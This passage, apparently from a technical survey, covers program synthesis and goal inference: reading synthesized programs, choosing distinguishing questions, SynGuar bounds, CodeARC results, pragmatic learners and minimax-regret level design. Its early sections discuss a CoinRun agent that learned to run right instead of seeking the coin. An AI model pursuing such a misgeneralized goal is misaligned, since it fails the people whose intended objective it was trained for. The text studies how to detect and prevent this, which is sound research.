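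GRACE would face the same tie. A reward function for touching the coin and one for reaching the end give matching values on every recorded state, so they have equal fitness. Training an agent on either would not distinguish them as long as the practice levels have the coin at the end, because the agent would visit the same states in both cases.

Whether the two programs are equally long depends on the language they are written in. Langosco and colleagues' agent received only pixels as input and acted by pressing keys. In a language of pixels and keys, "go right" needs one key and a way to dodge obstacles, while "go to the coin" also needs a way to recognize and locate a coin, so the program for going right would be much shorter. This fits the researchers' expectation that agents tend to learn substitutes made from simpler features, though nobody has shown that the network's preferences follow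 description length in any particular language.

### Does it help that people can read the program?

Sapora and colleagues present readability as a main advantage of their method because the reward is code that people can inspect and verify. With the two programs above, someone who wanted the agent to get coins and read goto(right_end) would know something was wrong before running it. Langosco and colleagues had to build levels with permeable walls and compare the critic's estimates on 950 images to learn as much about the CoinRun network, and they still allow that some other goal could explain the agent's behaviour.

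A program learner can also show the user other programs that fit the examples. Silver and colleagues' system keeps up to 25 policies with their weights and chooses each move by a vote among them, and DreamCoder keeps five programs per task. A user who saw both goto(coin) and goto(right_end) in a list would learn that the demonstrations hadn't settled whether the goal was the coin or the right end of the level. That may be more useful than seeing only the top program, because a user who had never imagined a coin in the middle of a level might read goto(right_end) and see nothing wrong. However, the list contains only programs the search reached, and it can fill up with different ways of writing the same rule, leaving out other rules.

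Reading the code has a more serious limit when the code is a reward function. The reward in CoinRun was correct, and a careful reader would have approved the line or two of Python needed to give a reward of 10 for the coin. The agent still learned to run to the right. When a system infers a reward from demonstrations, it may infer the wrong one, and the agent may separately learn the wrong goal from the reward. Reading the reward can expose only the first mistake. Reading a policy is different because the reader is checking the code that chooses the agent's actions.

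Even then, the reader depends on the names meaning what they appear to mean. If `coin` stands for a detector that fires on anything small and yellow, `goto(coin)` will lead the character to a yellow gem. The choice between colour and shape is now inside the detector, and if the detector is a neural network, that choice is again unreadable.

A critic of program learning could go further and object that reading the program shows which goal the system chose, but not why. Prior odds of four to one on goto(coin), for example, come from a library or a network, and if they come from a network, no line of code explains them. Reading the program therefore gives no assurance about the next task, where the same hidden preference may lead the system to choose right_end. On this view, synthesis separates the opaque part of the system from the part that runs but doesn't remove it.

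Even so, it is useful that the program is separate from the guidance model. A person who needs one program can check whether it is the one they want without knowing why the guidance model favoured it, and if the program is only two symbols long, they can tell at a glance. The CoinRun network's preference and behaviour are encoded in the same weights, so there is nothing to check separately from the network whose preferences are in doubt.

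This reply is convincing for a short policy that its user reads before running it. It is weak for a long program built from dozens of learned functions, and it fails for a system that writes and runs thousands of programs that nobody checks. In that last case the hidden preference matters again, and people would have to predict it. Brown and Young have made a start on this for neural agents, with a model that uses a few variables to predict from an agent's training history which objects it will prefer in mazes it has never seen. A guidance model's preferences should be easier to study, because researchers can give it a tie such as goto(coin) against goto(right_end) and read its probabilities for the two programs directly.

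## Inputs that tell the candidate programs apart

If a guidance model gives goto(coin) and goto(right_end) the same probability, its probabilities don't show which one a person meant. If it gives one a much higher probability, that one may still be wrong. A system can ask the person for more information instead of improving the model. A *distinguishing input* is an input on which two consistent programs give different outputs, so the right output rules out at least one of them. For "last" and "largest", the list [5, 3] is enough. An answer of 3 rules out "largest", and an answer of 5 rules out "last", even if the prior favoured "last" by two million to one.

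Some questions separate more programs than others. On [5, 3], "largest" and "largest odd number" both return 5, so an answer of 5 leaves two candidates. On [8, 5, 3], "last" returns 3, "largest" returns 8, "largest odd number" returns 5, and the lookup table returns 40. Because these outputs all differ, one answer would identify which of the four programs is correct.

### How many examples it takes without choosing them

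Wang, Baluta and colleagues (2021), in *SynGuar*, calculated how many examples a system needs if they arrive at random. They use a version of the Occam bound that counts the programs still consistent with the examples, instead of using a prior. If |H| programs remain, it is enough to see m further random examples, where

m > (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Any program that fits all of these then has an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

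In one task, the program must put commas between the first four words of a messy string. After one example, about 10⁴² programs fit. After two, about 10²⁰ fit, and the system picks one that takes the first two characters as the first word, because the first word happened to end after the second character in both examples. With ε = 5% and δ = 2%, the formula would then require about 1,000 more examples. After 12 examples, only 18 programs remain, and the formula requires 137 more examples, or 149 in total. SynGuar therefore waits until the number of consistent programs has fallen before it calculates how many more examples to request.

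Wang and colleagues built SynGuar into two program-learning systems for text. To guarantee an error of at most 5% with at least 98% probability, the first system needed about 197 examples on average, and it found the right program in 14 of 16 tasks. Without SynGuar, it received four random examples per task and solved none. The second system needed about 357 examples on average for the same guarantee and found the right program in 53 of 59 tasks. Without SynGuar, it received the two to ten examples supplied with each task and solved 36.

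The guarantee needs no assumption about which programs people tend to want, but random examples are inefficient because most of them don't separate the remaining programs. Suppose one list in twenty has its largest element somewhere other than the end. A learner would need 77 random lists for a 98% chance of seeing at least one. A learner that compares the programs "last" and "largest" can construct such a list immediately.

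### Choosing the question

*Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) describes how a system can choose its questions. When a spreadsheet tool picks the wrong program, the user has to find a row with a wrong output, which gets harder as the table grows. The tool could instead point to the row whose output would give it the most information about which program is right.

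*Entropy* measures uncertainty as the average of −log₂ p over the possibilities, where p is the probability of each. A program's output is fixed once the program is known, so an answer reduces the uncertainty about the program, on average, by the entropy of the answer. The next question that reduces uncertainty most is therefore the one whose answer is hardest to predict.

Suppose "last" has a probability of 1/2, "largest" 1/4, and "largest odd number" and the lookup table 1/8 each:

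| Question | Last | Largest | Largest odd | Lookup table | Average information | Least possible information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 7] | 7 | 7 | 7 | 40 | 0.54 bits | 0.19 bits |
| [3, 8] | 8 | 8 | 3 | 40 | 1.06 bits | 0.42 bits |
| [5, 3] | 3 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 1.41 bits | 1 bit |
| [8, 5, 3] | 3 | 8 | 5 | 40 | 1.75 bits | 1 bit |

The last column gives the information from the most likely answer. For [5, 7] that answer is 7, which has a probability of 7/8 and rules out only the lookup table.

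Choosing the best question at each step does not always give the shortest series of questions. Tiwari and colleagues show that finding the plan with the fewest questions in the worst case is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly for every problem. Still, choosing well at each step can greatly reduce the number of questions. In experiments in *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025), which concerns programs with neural networks as components, choosing questions at random took an average of 93.9 rounds to reach the right program, nearly 20 times as many as choosing each question to eliminate as many programs as possible in the worst case.

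### Asking questions with a language model as the prior

Tiwari and colleagues worked with a small language built for spreadsheets. Chan and Cotterell extend the idea to Python, with a language model as the program prior. Their method works as follows:

1. The language model reads the examples and writes 64 programs. The system discards those that don't fit.
2. The system runs the rest on a fixed set of 64 test inputs and groups the programs whose outputs all match. A group's probability is the total weight of its programs.
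3. If one group has more than half the probability, the system returns a program from that group.
4. Otherwise, it asks for the right output on the test input with the highest average information, removes the programs that get it wrong, and returns to step 3.

If too few programs survive, the language model writes new ones, with the latest answers added to its prompt. The new prompt changes how likely the model is to write each program. To correct for this, the system weights each program by its probability under the original prompt divided by its probability under the new one. A program that is four times as likely under the new prompt counts a quarter as much.

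Chan and Cotterell prove a limit on the number of questions. Let p be the prior probability of the intended program's group, after the first examples, and suppose p is at most 1/2. If every answer is certain to carry at least γ bits, the system stops after at most

⌊(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

questions, where the brackets mean rounding down. Each correct answer removes rivals and multiplies the intended group's share by at least 2^γ. With p = 1/8 and γ = 1, the share is at least 1/4 after one question and 1/2 after two, and it must exceed 1/2 by the third. Random examples behave differently, because halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number required. The permitted error doesn't appear in the formula for chosen questions, although a smaller one requires more test inputs, which can split the groups and make p smaller.

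They also show that the method returns a wrong program exactly when some group with a higher prior probability than the intended one fits every answer. This can happen before the system asks anything. Suppose, as before, that 45 of the consistent programs return the last element and 15 return the largest, all with equal weight. "Last" has 75% of the probability, so the system returns it without asking about [5, 3]. A stopping threshold of 95% would make it ask, but no practical threshold would do so if the prior favored the wrong group by two million to one.

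### The CodeARC results

Chan and Cotterell tested their method on *CodeARC* (2025), a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions that is unrelated to ARC's grids. A solver starts with a few examples and can request the outputs for inputs of its choice. In these tests, a solver could see at most 30 examples in all, and the functions had no informative names. They compared their method with an agent, a language model that chose which inputs to query and when to stop. Unlike their method, the agent could also submit two programs for checking and receive a counterexample if one was wrong.

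The table shows the percentage of functions each method got right. "No questions" means returning a program from the group that is most probable at the start.

| Model | Agent, 1 example | No questions, 1 example | Chosen questions, 1 example | Agent, 10 examples | Chosen questions, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.4 | 14.6 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 17.9 | 21.2 | 14.2 | 27.3 |
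| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.9 | 16.8 | 23.0 | 15.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.0 | 21.7 | 33.5 | 29.9 | 41.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6.3 | 15.9 | 24.1 | 11.3 | 33.2 |
| Ministral 8B | 23.9 | 13.6 | 17.1 | 26.4 | 22.6 |

The largest gain over the agent was 22 percentage points, for Olmo with ten starting examples. The exception was Ministral, with which the agent did better in both settings. All six models are small by current standards, so their low scores are weak evidence of what the best models could do.

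The questions accounted for only part of the gain. With one starting example, Olmo's score rose by about 18 points over the agent's, but almost ten of those points came from writing many programs and choosing the largest group, before any questions were asked. Across the six models, questions added between 2 and 12 points.

The choice of questions also made surprisingly little difference. The most informative questions saved about one example per problem compared with random ones, and for each model, accuracy varied by at most six points across four ways of choosing questions. One reason is that the system asked few questions. It had seen an average of only 2.3 to 2.7 examples when it returned a program, including the one it started with, so better questions could not reduce the number by much.

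The system stopped this early because the prior was overconfident. For every model, the group with the most prior probability was right far less often than that probability implied. The system normally returns a program only if its group has more than half the probability, so with an accurate prior, more than half of the returned programs should be right. With one starting example, between 28% and 48% were right, depending on the model. Part of this gap comes from programs that matched the target on all 64 test inputs but failed on others. Chan and Cotterell add that the benchmark's functions may differ from the programs people would find plausible, so the same priors might be better or worse calibrated for human requests.

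The other common failure is that the language model writes no program that fits all the answers, which happened in 13% to 49% of the runs. Better questions cannot fix this, but sampling more programs improved accuracy. In tests on three models, accuracy was still rising at 256 programs per problem.

### What a helpful person would have shown

The examples a person leaves out can also help identify the program they want. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2023) describes a user who gives the string 01 as an example of what a text pattern should match. The string fits both "some 0s followed by exactly one 1" and "some 0s followed by any number of 1s, or none". Someone who wanted the second pattern would probably have shown a string with no 1s, so the first is the better guess.

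Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, turn this reasoning, which linguists call *pragmatic*, into three steps:

1. A literal learner gives every consistent program the same probability.
2. A helpful person who wants a certain program picks each example with a probability proportional to the literal learner's chance of guessing that program from it.
3. A pragmatic learner assumes that a helpful person picked the examples, and uses Bayes's rule to work back to the program.

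Suppose the only candidates are "last", "largest" and "largest odd number", and the person can choose from the lists [2, 7], [1, 4, 9], [3, 8] and [5, 3]. The table shows how likely a helpful person is to give each example first:

| Example | Wants "last" | Wants "largest" | Wants "largest odd" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 7] → 7 | 2/13 | 1/5 | 2/13 |
| [1, 4, 9] → 9 | 2/13 | 1/5 | 2/13 |
| [3, 8] → 8 | 3/13 | 3/10 | 0 |
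| [3, 8] → 3 | 0 | 0 | 6/13 |
| [5, 3] → 3 | 6/13 | 0 | 0 |
| [5, 3] → 5 | 0 | 3/10 | 3/13 |

The person gave [2, 7] → 7 and [1, 4, 9] → 9. The first example rules nothing out, so the probabilities in the table also apply to the second. The probability of the pair is (1/5)² = 0.04 for someone who wants "largest" and (2/13)² ≈ 0.024 for someone who wants either of the others. The pragmatic learner therefore assigns a probability of 46% to "largest" and 27% to each of the other two, whereas the literal learner assigned a third to each.

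Someone who wanted "last" could have given [5, 3] → 3, which only "last" fits, and someone who wanted "largest odd number" could have given [3, 8] → 3. None of the available lists identifies "largest" alone, so someone who wants "largest" has less reason to avoid an ascending list.

This conclusion depends on the candidates and lists that the learner considers. If "last" and "largest" were the only candidates, the result would be an even split between them, because a helpful person who wanted either one would be equally likely to use [5, 3]. A real person may also give two ascending lists without considering any alternatives.

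Pu and colleagues therefore tested whether people communicate in roughly this way. In their study, 48 participants placed a few symbols, one at a time, to try to make a robot reproduce patterns on a grid. They needed fewer symbols with a robot that used the pragmatic method than with a literal robot.

The full calculation compares every program with every possible example, which is impractical in a large language. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023) approximates it with two neural networks, one that proposes examples for a program and one that guesses programs from examples. The researchers repeatedly selected the most informative examples for a program and trained both networks on them. Eleven people then described 340 text patterns to three systems, giving up to ten examples for each pattern. The pragmatic system identified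 66.1% of its patterns, compared with 43.4% for a literal system and 58.7% for one trained on 400 sets of examples written by people. A guess counted as correct only if it matched exactly the same strings as the intended pattern, so these figures measure recovery of the intended rule more directly than scores on a few hidden outputs do.

### Levels where an agent's goals come apart

In CoinRun, the counterpart of [5, 3] is a level where the coin is not at the right-hand end. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied *minimax-regret training*, which searches for such levels. An agent's *regret* in a level is the best possible reward minus the reward the agent earns. An adversary chooses levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them to reduce its regret.

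An agent that always runs right loses little reward in ordinary training when few levels place the coin away from the right-hand end. An adversary that finds those levels can select only them, which gives the agent a strong incentive to learn about the coin.

They prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average reward is within ε of the best possible under any mixture of the available levels. In their basic setting, the agent sees the whole level, so an ideal agent would have no regret in any level. An agent within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each level, and so at most ε on average. The proof doesn't require anyone to know in advance which wrong goal the agent might learn.

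In practice, the adversary has to find the levels and estimate their regret. One method stores levels with high estimated regret and reuses them, and a stronger one also makes small random changes to them. In the maze with the cheese usually in a corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of the levels had it elsewhere, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest method, using exact regret values, worked in all three kinds of maze at every nonzero proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000.

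When no training level separated the goals, the methods that only reused levels failed. The stronger method could still succeed if its random changes could produce such a level. In one case, opening chests with keys, it did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from the best reward the agent had earned so far. Agents rarely did well by chance in the separating levels, so the method underestimated the reward possible there and overlooked those levels.

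These results assume that the developers can train the agent in levels that separate the goals, and that the reward is correct in those levels. A correct reward is easy to provide for the coin because the game already rewards only the coin, so no person has to answer a question. A reward that someone wrote with only ordinary levels in mind may be wrong in unusual ones, and the adversary would then train the agent thoroughly on the mistake.

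### When a question does not settle the choice

The answers a program learner receives usually come from people, and people make mistakes. If someone who wants "largest" types 3 for [5, 3], a strict learner permanently discards "largest". The most informative questions can also take the most work to answer. In *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a user named Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. Her first edited photo also fits the rules "blur everyone who isn't smiling" and "blur everyone who isn't blonde". A crowded photo might separate these rules well, but Alice would have to mark every face correctly.

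The Socrates system asks users multiple-choice questions instead of requesting outputs. For example, it describes an imaginary photo with three people and asks which faces should stay clear. For the list programs, a similar question would be "If the largest element is not the last, should the program return the largest or the last?" In tests on tables, nested data and images, users answered such questions 38% more accurately than requests for outputs. Socrates found the intended program in every task, while earlier methods failed on up to 36% of them.

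Sometimes the learner can get partial information without asking anyone. *WebRelate* (Inala and Singh, 2018) describes a system that learns to build the web address for each row of a spreadsheet. A program that fits the user's example but produces an invalid address for another row must be wrong. Rejecting such programs helped the system learn the addresses from fewer than 1.2 examples on average. This check would not help with "last" and "largest", since both return a possible answer for every list.

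A question can also separate only the programs that the learner has found. If every program in its sample returns the last element, they all return 3 on [5, 3], so the learner would not normally choose that input as a question. If it did and the user answered 5, the answer would show that all the candidates are wrong. Socrates has the same limit, because its multiple-choice answers come from the candidate programs.

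It also matters which inputs a system can ask about. Chan and Cotterell's system can ask only about its 64 test inputs, which a language model generates after being given some examples. If those inputs are all ascending lists, the system can never ask about [5, 3]. In their experiments, the language model was normally given ten examples when generating the test inputs, even if the solver started with one. When it was given only the solver's one example, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points for five of the models, but from 34.2% to 28.0% for Qwen2.5 32B.

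In the first two editions of ARC, each puzzle comes with a fixed set of example pairs, so a solver can't ask for the correct output on another grid. It can still run its candidate programs on the test grid. If they all produce the same output, any disagreement on other grids doesn't affect the score. If their outputs differ, the test grid distinguishes the programs, but its correct output is what the solver has to predict.
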